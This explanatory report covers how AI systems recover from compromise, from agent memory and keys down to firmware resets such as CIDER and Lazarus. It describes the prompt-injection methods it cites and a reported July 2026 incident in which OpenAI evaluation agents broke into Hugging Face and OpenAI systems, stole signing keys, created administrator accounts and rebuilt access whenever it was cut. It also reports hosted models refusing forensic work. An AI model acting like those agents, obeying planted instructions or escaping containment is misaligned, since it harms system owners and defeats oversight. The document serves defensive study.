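# Self-repairing security for AI systems after compromise

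## What compromise and repair mean for an AI system

Self-repairing security is the part of computer security that deals with recovering from attacks that have already succeeded. A system is *compromised* when an attacker can read or change a part of it that only its owner should control. *Self-repair* means detecting or assuming a compromise and returning to a trusted state without a person doing each step. Engineers have wanted such systems since at least the early 2000s. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues observe in *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) that most systems in use today heal themselves only by restarting failed processes or shifting load to cope with downtime. AI systems add to the problem because they contain a trained model whose behaviour no programmer wrote out, and many also keep a memory that the model rewrites as it works.

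### A running example

Suppose a wholesale company uses an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. This one reads a mailbox, looks up orders, prepares payments and keeps notes from one day to the next. An attacker emails it an invoice containing instructions in hidden text to note that a certain supplier has a new bank account and that the change needs no confirmation, and then to send a settings file to an outside address. The agent does both. Its memory now contains the false note, and the attacker has a copy of the settings file, which includes the access keys the agent uses to log in to the company's accounting system.

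*Prompt injection* is a technique in which text in the material a model reads steers the model as though its owner had written the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this works because a language model takes in trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of text. Developers add markers to separate the two, but persistent attackers have so far got around them.

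The company is invented, but the same paper describes a real counterpart to each half of the attack. In the first, a flaw in ChatGPT's app for Mac computers let a malicious document or website plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. In the second, a prompt hidden in a code file caused the programming agent Claude Code to read access keys and send them out with `ping`, a network command that the product allowed without human approval. The intruder may also be an AI system, as when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

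### What an attacker can alter

In the example, the damage is in the agent's memory and keys. A more capable attacker could have reached other layers, and "clean" means something different in each.

The bottom layer consists of the firmware and the host. *Firmware* is software stored in a device's permanent memory, where it survives a loss of power; the US standards institute NIST notes that on many devices it rarely or never changes. The host is the operating system and the other programs on which the model runs. This layer is clean when everything the machine loads, from power-on onward, is a version the owner approved. A *cryptographic hash* makes it practical to compare the loaded files with the approved ones. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same fingerprint. A *digital signature* also identifies who approved the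 file. The signer computes it with a *secret key*, a number that only the signer should know, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

An attacker who controls the component that checks a system for compromise can make it approve anything. Every repair scheme therefore depends on a *root of trust*, a small component that the designers assume will stay uncompromised and from which they rebuild trust in everything else. It is often a chip or unalterable code that inspects the operating system before the machine loads it. Many processors also offer a *trusted execution environment*, a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine to protect the secrets of the code inside, even from a malicious operating system.

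Keys are clean when only authorized parties know them. No inspection can establish this, because a thief who copies a key changes neither the key nor the company's settings file. The only way to restore a clean state is to issue new keys and have every service refuse the old ones.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that are set by training and determine what the model outputs. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on far fewer examples, that changes the weights. An attacker who can fine-tune a model may add a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, gives the example of a secret phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. A hash can show that the weights on a company's server are the ones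 it installed. Finding out whether those weights already had a backdoor when they were installed is much harder, because the hash of a backdoored file still matches if the file hasn't changed since then.

The *agent state* consists of the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape what an agent does later. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) count a file as agent state if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or what it remembers. Agent state is clean if it holds only what the owner or the agent's legitimate work put there. Checking it against a fixed hash is of little use, because the agent has to keep writing to it. The operating system also cannot easily tell a bad entry from a good one, because the attacker acts through the agent. The false note about the bank account can arrive from the same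 program, in the same file and by the same kind of write as a legitimate note about delivery times.

Finally, *safeguards* make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Some are trained into the weights, and others are added components, such as a content filter. Safeguards are in a clean state when the added components are present and switched on, and the model still refuses what it refused before the attack. The owner can verify a filter's code by checking its hash. After a legitimate fine-tuning run, though, a hash can't show whether trained refusals are intact, because the weights were supposed to change, so the owner has to test the model's behaviour instead.

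### The repair cycle

Guides to incident response differ in how they divide up the work, but for the invoice agent it comes to this:

1. Detect or presume. The company notices a payment to a strange account. Or it notices nothing, and resets the agent periodically on the assumption that something may be wrong.
2. Contain. It disables the payment tool and revokes the copied keys. Before it changes the memory, it saves a copy for the investigators.
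3. Restore. It returns the agent's state to a *recovery point*, a saved earlier state, from before the invoice arrived. It also removes the invoice and closes the route by which hidden text became an instruction.
4. Replace keys. It issues new ones to the restored agent.
5. Verify. It tests the restored agent, including against a repeat of the original attack.
6. Resume. It gives the tools back, a few at a time, and watches more closely than before.

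Most of this carries over from ordinary practice. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to check the restored systems again, with the root cause fixed, before returning them to use. It adds that the hardware may need to be replaced if the intruder is highly sophisticated and their methods are not fully known. For AI systems specifically, the Coalition for Secure AI adds resetting the memory, disabling the agent's tools, rolling the model back to a secure version and removing poisoned data.

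The order matters. If the company gave the agent new keys while the attacker's instructions were still in its memory, the agent could send out the new keys as well. If it cleaned the memory but left the invoice in the mailbox, the agent could read the invoice again and write the same note. Designers of conventional recovery systems have made the second mistake. *Survivor* (2019), a paper on intrusion recovery for ordinary operating systems, describes a predecessor named SHELF that quarantined infected files during recovery and lifted the quarantine as soon as recovery finished. The vulnerability was still there, so the attacker could reinfect the machine.

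Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as halting an infected program or moving a machine to an isolated network, and some eradication. They describe recovery as work for people. When NIST published the previous edition of their guide in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### Why an attack is harder to recover from than a fault

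Restarting a crashed program usually works, because the fault that caused the crash seldom recurs at once. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) distinguishes accidental faults, which are infrequent and random, from intrusions, which are intentional. A program restarted after an intrusion still has the same vulnerability, and the attacker can exploit it again.

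Ciocarlie and colleagues give three reasons why healing from attacks has lagged behind healing from faults. First, the response has to take effect during the attack, before the exploit succeeds, and people are generally too slow for that. Second, programs differ in their logic and in which functions a repair can safely alter, so a recovery strategy for one application does not transfer to another. Third, choosing a correct repair requires difficult reasoning. The repairer must work out the program's purpose at the moment of the attack and how far the damage to its data extends, then find a fix that makes the data consistent again, since some fixes only hide the symptom. Ciocarlie and colleagues hope that AI agents can quickly write repairs suited to each case, but they report no test of this.

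A badly chosen repair can leave the owner worse off than a crash. *From STEM to SEAD* (Locasto, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007) gives the classic example. Its system, STEM, ran each protected function of a program provisionally. If an exploit occurred during the function, STEM undid the function's changes to memory and returned a made-up value, typically an error code, so that the program could carry on. This is dangerous if the vulnerable function checks passwords and the program treats any return value other than 0 as a successful login. An error code such as −1 would then let the attacker in, whereas without the repair the attacker could only have crashed the service.

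Locasto and colleagues also reported that this way of masking errors failed about 12% of the time. Their remedy was a *repair policy*, a separate file in which an administrator specifies what must be true after a repair. In this case, the administrator specifies that a failed password check returns 0. If STEM could not complete and validate a repair, it crashed the program. The policy keeps the attacker out only because someone who understood the program defined a safe failure in advance.

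The same kind of bad repair could harm the invoice agent. Chen and colleagues point out that some agents treat an unreadable file as a missing one and carry on with defaults, which an attacker could exploit by blocking access to the file. A repair tool that quarantined the invoice agent's rules because someone had tampered with them would have the same effect, and the agent would keep working without the rule that large payments need approval.

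Memory attacks also change the time pressure that Ciocarlie and colleagues describe. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on AI agents, found that 31 of the 34 catalogued attacks on memory and on retrieved documents take effect only when the agent later recalls the planted content. The false bank details may do nothing until the supplier's next invoice. This delay gives the defender time that is seldom available against an ordinary exploit, but several of the saved recovery points may contain the note by the time anyone notices.

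### How little research concerns repair

Truong-Le and colleagues drew on 98 sources, up to July 2026, and extracted 452 distinct safeguards. They sorted these by what each one does.

| Type of safeguard | What it does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Blocks the attack from entering | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Identifies suspicious content or behaviour | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limits the effects of a successful attack | 48 | 10.6% |
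| Corrective | Removes or repairs compromised state | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Supports the response afterwards, e.g. by revocation and notification | 2 | 0.4% |

In this report, "repair" covers the last two rows, which contain 16 of the 452 safeguards. The reviewers also listed 660 pairs in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack. For 382 of these pairs, nobody had evaluated the safeguard against the attack. Of the other 278, 32 were graded "strong", meaning that little of the attack's success remained under the test conditions, 107 were graded partial, and 139 were graded limited.

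These counts describe published research and don't directly measure what companies do. The types of safeguard are also not sharply separated. Two coders working independently agreed on a safeguard's type in 69% of the cases they could compare, before the reviewers settled their disagreements. Reclassifying a few entries would change the figure of 2 considerably but barely affect the overall pattern. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a separate survey of agents with persistent memory, found a similar pattern, with only 27 of the 435 works it covers offering any mechanism for rolling an agent back.

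### What repair can and cannot reach

Some of the company's losses are losses of *integrity*, meaning that something has the wrong content and a good copy can replace it. These include damage to the agent's memory, its settings, the host software and the weights. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, backups that the agent could not reach restored every corruption they tried. But the backups could not show which of them to trust, and restoring an older one may erase whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. Deletion without a backup can be incomplete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) names this as the central risk, because the information may remain available after the system has carried out the requested deletion. For example, an agent that had already copied the false bank details into a summary would still have them.

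Keys need to be replaced, and restoring old ones from a backup does harm because the attacker may hold them. This is another reason to replace keys after the restoration rather than before.

Copied data and completed actions are beyond repair in either sense. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that returning a conversation to an earlier point does not undo a file the agent wrote or a request it sent. The file can at least be restored from a backup, but a payment is in somebody else's system. Locasto and colleagues described this case in 2007. If a browser exploit starts a PayPal transfer, their tool can regain control of the local machine, but the user still has no automatic recourse with PayPal. Stolen weights are also beyond repair, because whoever has the file can keep running the model, even though a stolen key stops working once every service refuses it.

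Careless restoration can add to these losses. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent restored to a checkpoint saved just before an irreversible action repeated the action in all 10 trials, but in none of 10 trials without a restoration. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again, and the recipient's system does not recognise the duplicate because the agent generates a new reference number. Before the wholesale company turns its agent back on, it therefore needs a list of every payment already sent, kept where the agent cannot change it. The company also has to call the bank about the money that went to the attacker's account.

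## How Hugging Face recovered from the July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download, so tampering there could spread to many other systems. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents running on those models entered Hugging Face's production systems. No person directed them, and they seem to have been looking for the test's answers. Both companies later described the cleanup in unusual detail, including parts that went badly.

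Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July. A much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. It covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that period elsewhere. They were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

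### Raising the alarm

Hugging Face collects activity records from its machines and uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise among the anomalies. The company reported that it discovered the compromise when this system connected several of these signals.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several monitoring tools produced warnings during the attack, but the warnings never got a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, explains on the blog of the security training organisation SANS that the early probing looked like a series of low-confidence events, each too minor to escalate. The weekend probably contributed to the delay. The agents carried out 7,677 of their recorded actions on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face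 later made severe alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July.

### Working out what the agents had done

Hugging Face's reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that, while stopping the intrusion, responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, then matched them against Hugging Face's records. The figure therefore counts only the actions they could recover, and a more careful intruder might have left far less evidence.

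The log had too many entries to read by hand, so Hugging Face ran language-model agents over it. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

The list of credentials was especially important because it showed which keys the company had to replace. The intruders had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that responders found after decoding the traffic.

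Hugging Face first tried to do the forensic analysis with frontier models that commercial providers run on their own servers, but the models refused. The analysis required submitting real attack commands in bulk, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines, and the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

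Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident happens. It did not argue that hosted models should drop their safeguards. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted the company to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work, though Lee, in his SANS post, considers an exception process no substitute for a model the team has already tested. Refusals would be a bigger problem for a fully automatic repair. Hugging Face's staff could look for another model when the first ones refused, but an automatic procedure would stop unless somebody had given it an alternative beforehand.

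### Rebuilding machines and replacing credentials

People did most of the remaining work. Hugging Face's engineers fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the intruder had rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a single path, so making these repairs one at a time would not have been enough.

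The disclosure mentions rebuilding only the compromised machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the industry report that Lee co-wrote, gives a larger figure of roughly a third of the company's infrastructure. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* explains the difference. The agents had scattered harmless pieces of the test's code around the network, and these closely resembled *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's presence in an operating system. Whenever responders couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the machine, so the work took longer than they had expected.

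This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because a rootkit left in place could undo the whole recovery, and an unnecessary rebuild only takes extra time. It was also feasible because the responders had clean *images*, stored copies of the software a machine starts from, so they could replace a machine without first working out what was wrong with it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists this kind of infrastructure, in which operators replace machines instead of modifying them, among the things that worked. The same method would work for the invoice agent's host, but not for the agent's memory.

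By 16 July Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and had begun replacing others as a precaution. According to iTnews, the cleanup eventually covered every credential. The company also recommended that users replace their own access tokens. It introduced stricter *admission controls*, the rules that determine which programs may start on a group of machines and with what privileges.

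Hugging Face credits AI with the detection and log analysis, and thanks its teams for working around the clock on the response. Scripts presumably did much of the mechanical work of rebuilding and issuing keys. But people chose what to rebuild and when to cut access, so the recovery fell short of self-repair despite a great deal of automated help.

### What "no evidence of tampering" means

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted apps. It made a stronger statement about its published packages and its container images (the packaged software that its servers run), which it said it had "verified clean".

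According to noze, the company checked the images and packages by comparing each file's hash with the expected one, which is reliable as long as the intruder could not also change the record of expected hashes. The statement about public models is based on a search of the logs, so its reliability depends on the logs and on the people or programs searching them. The plain search for stolen secrets had missed most of them. Hash checks are harder to apply to public models because users legitimately change them all the time and the platform may have no independent record of what a recent upload should contain.

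The agents had gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Dubach calls results of this kind "bounded findings" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Even if no unauthorised package went out, the intruder may have had the access to send one.

By 27 July Hugging Face was more definite, saying that the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with the test, and that no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. This was still the company's own account, and noze noted at the time that it lacked independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI later reported that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, a loss that repairs could not undo.

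### OpenAI's own repairs

The agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and OpenAI's first repair failed. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July, they had a rebuilt server running with the known flaws blocked. OpenAI resumed testing the highly capable agents on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server using a different, previously unknown flaw.

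A stolen key caused another failure. On 13 July, agents took the key that the server used to sign login tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. They could have kept doing so after the server was cleaned, as long as the key remained valid.

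An automatic alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July started a more thorough response. OpenAI began revoking affected credentials that day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The company also started a full rebuild of the compromised group of machines.

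That same day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion, which is how OpenAI discovered that its models were probably the intruders. A few days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data.

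Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked down the weights, but on 29 July, OpenAI shut down one more version that it had missed.

Although the alerts in this sequence were automatic, people made the decisions, including the one in June to let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test when nobody responds to an alert. This would make containment automatic in at least one case, but it would also stop some tests unnecessarily.

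### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the law's main provision on the security of high-risk AI systems, which include those used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as training data poisoning. The article also mentions backup plans as one way to cope with faults. It sets no time limit for recovery and no test for deciding that a system is clean again.

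These duties are not yet in force. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, notes that amendments to the Act have postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Under the Recover function of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary for private companies, organisations should check that backups are intact before restoring from them, check the restored systems, and confirm that normal operation has resumed. They should also set criteria for declaring the recovery over and keep those affected informed. Hugging Face's hash checks and its two public accounts are consistent with these steps. But the framework covers all kinds of computer systems and does not specify how to check a backup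 of a model's weights or an agent's memory.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It applies from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion ended. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise triggers this duty only if it causes harm. Even if the invoice agent counted as high-risk, its owner would not have to report the planted bank details just because they were in its memory.

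The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that they must cover an agent's tool calls or memory writes. With input from 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a fuller list of what to record, including every change to memory, the origin of outside data, the tools the agent used and the identity under which it used them. They recommend tamper-resistant storage, since a compromised agent might alter its own logs. They also warn that attackers could exploit agents that analyse incidents or file the reports. Hugging Face's log-reading agents faced this risk because much of what they read came from the intruder.

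Such records would help with repair as well as reporting, because they would show which recovery points predate a false note. The legal minimum of six months may be too short, though, because an attacker can plant a compromise in small steps that may go unrecognised for longer than that.

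## Forcing a compromised machine to reset

Rebuilding a machine from a clean image, as Hugging Face did, works only if the owner can make the machine load that image. Malware that controls the operating system also controls the restart command, so it can ignore the command or fake a restart on the screen while it keeps running.

Even a real restart may bring the malware back. Satellite operators rely on resets as a last line of defence, but *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), an analysis of the flight software framework cFS, found that a reset cannot guarantee a clean system. At every boot, cFS runs startup scripts from permanent memory and launches the listed programs without checking them. It also lets programs preserve their data across resets.

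Engineers handle ordinary crashes with a *watchdog timer*, a hardware counter that resets the machine unless the software regularly restarts its count. A crashed program stops restarting the count, but malware can keep restarting it as easily as legitimate software can. The owner therefore needs a timer that malware cannot postpone and startup code that malware cannot change.

### Dominance and the CIDER design

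Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, set out to recover large fleets of connected devices, such as traffic lights and lift controllers, without sending a technician to each one. The owner's server, which they call the *hub*, has *dominance* over a device if it can force the device, within a bounded time, to run any code the hub chooses. For a traffic light, the bound might be an hour, and the code might be repaired firmware or just a routine that flashes red. Dominance goes further than *attestation*, in which hardware signs a statement of what software a machine has loaded, because it lets the owner replace the wrong software rather than only detect it.

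The CIDER system depends on *latches*, hardware locks that software can close but only a reset can open. CIDER's own code runs first after every reset, then latches its code and secrets and starts the ordinary firmware. An attacker who then takes complete control of the firmware still cannot change what will run after the next reset. Because the trusted and untrusted code never run at the same time, CIDER avoids the complicated hardware that isolates programs sharing a processor, which has been a frequent source of security flaws.

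In outline, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The device resets and CIDER's boot code starts. It derives the device's keys from a secret in the hardware, then latches the secret so that later software cannot read it.
2. The boot code computes a hash of the installed firmware and sends it to the hub with a signature. The exchange includes a *nonce*, a random number used only once, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old approval.
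3. If the hub accepts the firmware, it returns a signed approval. If not, the device downloads the version that the hub specifies, checks the hub's signature on it and installs it. Xu and colleagues call this *gated boot*.
4. The boot code closes the remaining latches, starts an *authenticated watchdog timer* with a period of, say, one day, and starts the firmware.
5. From time to time the firmware requests a *deferral ticket*, a signed message from the hub that adds time to the timer. The timer ignores anything without a valid signature and the current nonce, so malware cannot postpone the reset by itself.
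6. When the owner learns of a compromise, the hub stops issuing tickets. The timer runs out, the device resets, and the cycle begins again with gated boot.

Like CIDER, ordinary *secure boot* checks firmware before running it. If the check fails, a device with ordinary secure boot doesn't start, whereas CIDER fetches replacement firmware.

Contacting the hub at every boot takes several seconds. To avoid this delay, working firmware can collect a *boot ticket*, an approval for the next boot, in advance. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because firmware that already holds a boot ticket can survive one more reset after the hub finds it is compromised. A shorter timer period limits the extra time the compromised firmware can run.

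The networking code is large and exposed to attack, so CIDER runs it as a separate module under the same restrictions as the firmware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in this module loses control of the device at the next reset, but may be able to reinfect it until somebody blocks the attacker's traffic.

CIDER does not detect attacks, so the owner has to notice the compromise and then prepare clean firmware. Later designs have added detection to speed up recovery, according to *Cyber Resilience for IoT*. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker works remotely, the hardware behaves as specified, the hub is secure, and nobody can block the device's network connection indefinitely.

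The CIDER prototype ran on three commercial boards. No existing microcontroller had an authenticated watchdog timer, so a second small board, attached to the first, served as the timer. Its processor cost less than $3. The table gives the time in seconds from reset to the start of the firmware.

| Board and price | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a boot ticket | With a firmware update |
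|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, $240 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, $35 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 |
| Nucleo-L476RG, $15 | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

The update in this test was only 4 kilobytes, and a full operating system would take longer to download. Once the devices were running, fetching a ticket every minute slowed test programs by at most 0.64% on average. A real deployment would fetch one only every few hours.

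### Lazarus: the same timer without extra hardware

On the cheapest devices, CIDER's external timer is about as complex as the device it protects. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a successor, Lazarus, that puts the timer and latches into software inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated region of the processor that many inexpensive chips now have.

Lazarus builds its authenticated timer from the chip's ordinary watchdog, which only the isolated code can reach. Such watchdogs usually run for a few minutes at most, but the owner may want a period of hours or weeks. Shortly before it expires, the watchdog sends a warning signal. The isolated code then subtracts one from a stored number and restarts the watchdog, unless the number has fallen below zero. With a one-minute watchdog and a starting number of ten, the device runs for about ten minutes before it resets. A valid ticket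 from the hub restores the number.

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments. Such attacks do little harm to Lazarus, because the part that keeps running alongside the firmware holds no secrets and only has to keep working.

Lazarus also deals with attackers who would destroy a device rather than lose control of it. Malware can wear out flash memory by writing to it constantly, or put the chip into a deep sleep in which the watchdog's clock stops. Lazarus makes the firmware send write and sleep requests through the isolated code, which limits writes and blocks sleep states that would stop the clock.

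The prototype ran on an NXP microcontroller and took up about 14% of its flash memory. It started the firmware in under 1.5 seconds with a boot ticket, and in under 16 seconds when it first had to download and install a 58-kilobyte update. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time.

Some attacks persist in data that the hash doesn't cover, such as a settings file that the firmware reads at startup. The device then reports the correct hash, so the hub keeps issuing tickets. *The Lazarus Effect* argues that the owner can still recover the device by sending an update that fixes the vulnerable code and the malicious data, but somebody has to discover the problem first. A forced reset would also leave the invoice agent's false note in place, along with any backdoor in model weights that the machine reloads.

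### Where the guarantee fails

In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024), Syafiq Al Atiiq and Christian Gehrmann dispute both projects' promise of unconditional recovery. They tested their attacks on Lazarus because CIDER's code is not public, and argue that CIDER has the same problems because its design is similar. The paper is also a chapter of Al Atiiq's thesis, *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025).

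One attack placed a hostile Wi-Fi router between the device and the hub. Once the device had started normally, the router changed a single bit in the messages passing through it. The signatures no longer matched, so the hub issued no tickets. The device soon reset, failed to register with the hub again, and sat idle until the timer reset it an hour later. This repeated every hour. In the first hour, the device did useful work for 59.83 seconds, or 1.66% of the time.

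The CIDER and Lazarus papers discuss tampering with messages, but they assume network operators would notice and stop any long attack. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of network-layer denial-of-service attacks in one quarter of 2015 lasted more than a day. That figure is weak support for the assumption, since a home router that alters one bit is much less conspicuous than a flood of traffic. An attacker who tampers with messages can't install software, because the device still checks signatures, but the owner can't install any either. The time limit in the definition of dominance therefore holds only while the network works.

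The other attack came from the device's own software. Lazarus ran on a version of FreeRTOS, a small operating system, that had a known flaw in how it reserves memory for message queues. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann modified Lazarus so that an application could change the size of its network queue, then set the size to 1 gigabyte. The queue could not start, so the device lost its connection and received no tickets, and the timer reset the device. If the setting survived the reset, the cycle repeated.

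This is weaker evidence against Lazarus than the router attack, since the flaw was in FreeRTOS and the researchers had to change Lazarus to expose it. It does show that the hub cannot distinguish a broken network from broken firmware, because in both cases it stops receiving valid ticket requests. Lazarus has a separate downloader that is meant to contact the hub after a reset. But if the firmware's hash is unchanged and nobody has identified the fault, the hub will approve the same firmware again.

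To tell the two cases apart, their device resets into a separate verification program when it cannot get a ticket, and this program tries to fetch one itself. If it succeeds, the network is fine and the main software is probably at fault, so the hub can order an update. If it fails, the device switches to a minimal program that needs no tickets and performs only essential work, such as saving sensor readings. The device then checks the connection at increasing intervals and returns to normal only when the hub confirms that the connection is back. The hub can also include commands, such as a reset, in its replies to ticket requests.

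Under the router attack, the revised device was operational for 99.95% of an hour. This figure counts time spent running the minimal program as normal operation, and Xu and colleagues had already suggested a similar "safe mode" for devices that lose contact with the hub. The difference between 99.95% and 1.66% therefore partly reflects the fact that only the revised prototype has a safe mode.

The owner also loses some control while the minimal program runs, because withholding tickets no longer forces a reset. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann accept this and call their version "best effort dominance". Their prototype added 23,209 lines of code. For lack of space, it kept the verification program in unprotected memory, which they say a real product must not do. They knew of no real-world use of CIDER, Lazarus or their own design.

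### Protecting, detecting and recovering firmware

Larger computers contain many pieces of firmware, in components such as the main board, the disks and the network card. NIST's main guidance on securing them is SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), which organises the work under three headings:

- *Protection* means that only authenticated updates can change the firmware and the critical settings it uses.
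- *Detection* means finding out when either has become corrupted.
- *Recovery* means restoring them to a good state, from a copy on the machine or from elsewhere.

Protection, detection and recovery each need their own root of trust. Protection and detection often rely on a chain of checks at startup. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small piece of unchangeable code verifies the next program before handing over control. Recovery also needs a clean copy of the firmware and a way to install it while the main firmware is unusable. Dominance adds the ability for a remote owner to force the whole process on an uncooperative machine within a fixed time, which NIST's guidelines do not require.

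An attacker can get past a signature check by installing an old version of the firmware that has a valid signature but a known flaw. A *version counter*, a number in protected hardware that can only go up, prevents this. Often, each increase permanently burns a tiny fuse, so it can't be undone. When a manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, the update raises the counter, and the startup code then rejects any firmware with a lower version number.

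The counter can make recovery harder. If the backup copy of the firmware is older than the counter allows, the machine will reject it during recovery, so the owner has to update the backup too. The owner also cannot go back to the previous version if the new one is faulty. CIDER instead uses the hub to determine which firmware is acceptable. This is more flexible, but the device must be able to reach the hub or already hold an approval.

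### Proving that the memory is clean

All these methods depend on some hardware or secret that the attacker has not reached. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method that relies less on such protections. In their *proof of secure erasure*, a device shows that it has overwritten its entire memory, including any malware.

The owner's computer, called the verifier, sends the device as much random data as the device's writable memory can hold. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can store it only by overwriting everything else. To prove that it has stored the data, the device computes a fingerprint of it, using the last part to arrive as the key. If the key came first, malware could compute the fingerprint piece by piece as the data came in, without storing it. Once the verifier has confirmed the fingerprint, it sends clean software.

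The device needs a small, unalterable program to receive the data. The verifier also has to cut the device off from other machines during the test, because one of them could store the random data for the malware. But the device needs no secret key of its own, so the proof still works if the attacker has copied every secret on it.

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, use timing for a similar purpose. Their device restores a saved clean state, and an external verifier then sends it a random calculation that covers the whole of its fast memory:

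H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ (mod p)

Here vᵢ is the content of memory position i, sᵢ and x come from fresh random numbers, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and p is a prime number. If the memory differs from the clean state, the chance of getting the right answer anyway is at most 1 in p − 1. Malware can still produce the right answer by moving between fast memory and slower storage during the calculation, but this takes time. One move adds too little delay to measure reliably, so the device repeats the calculation hundreds of times.

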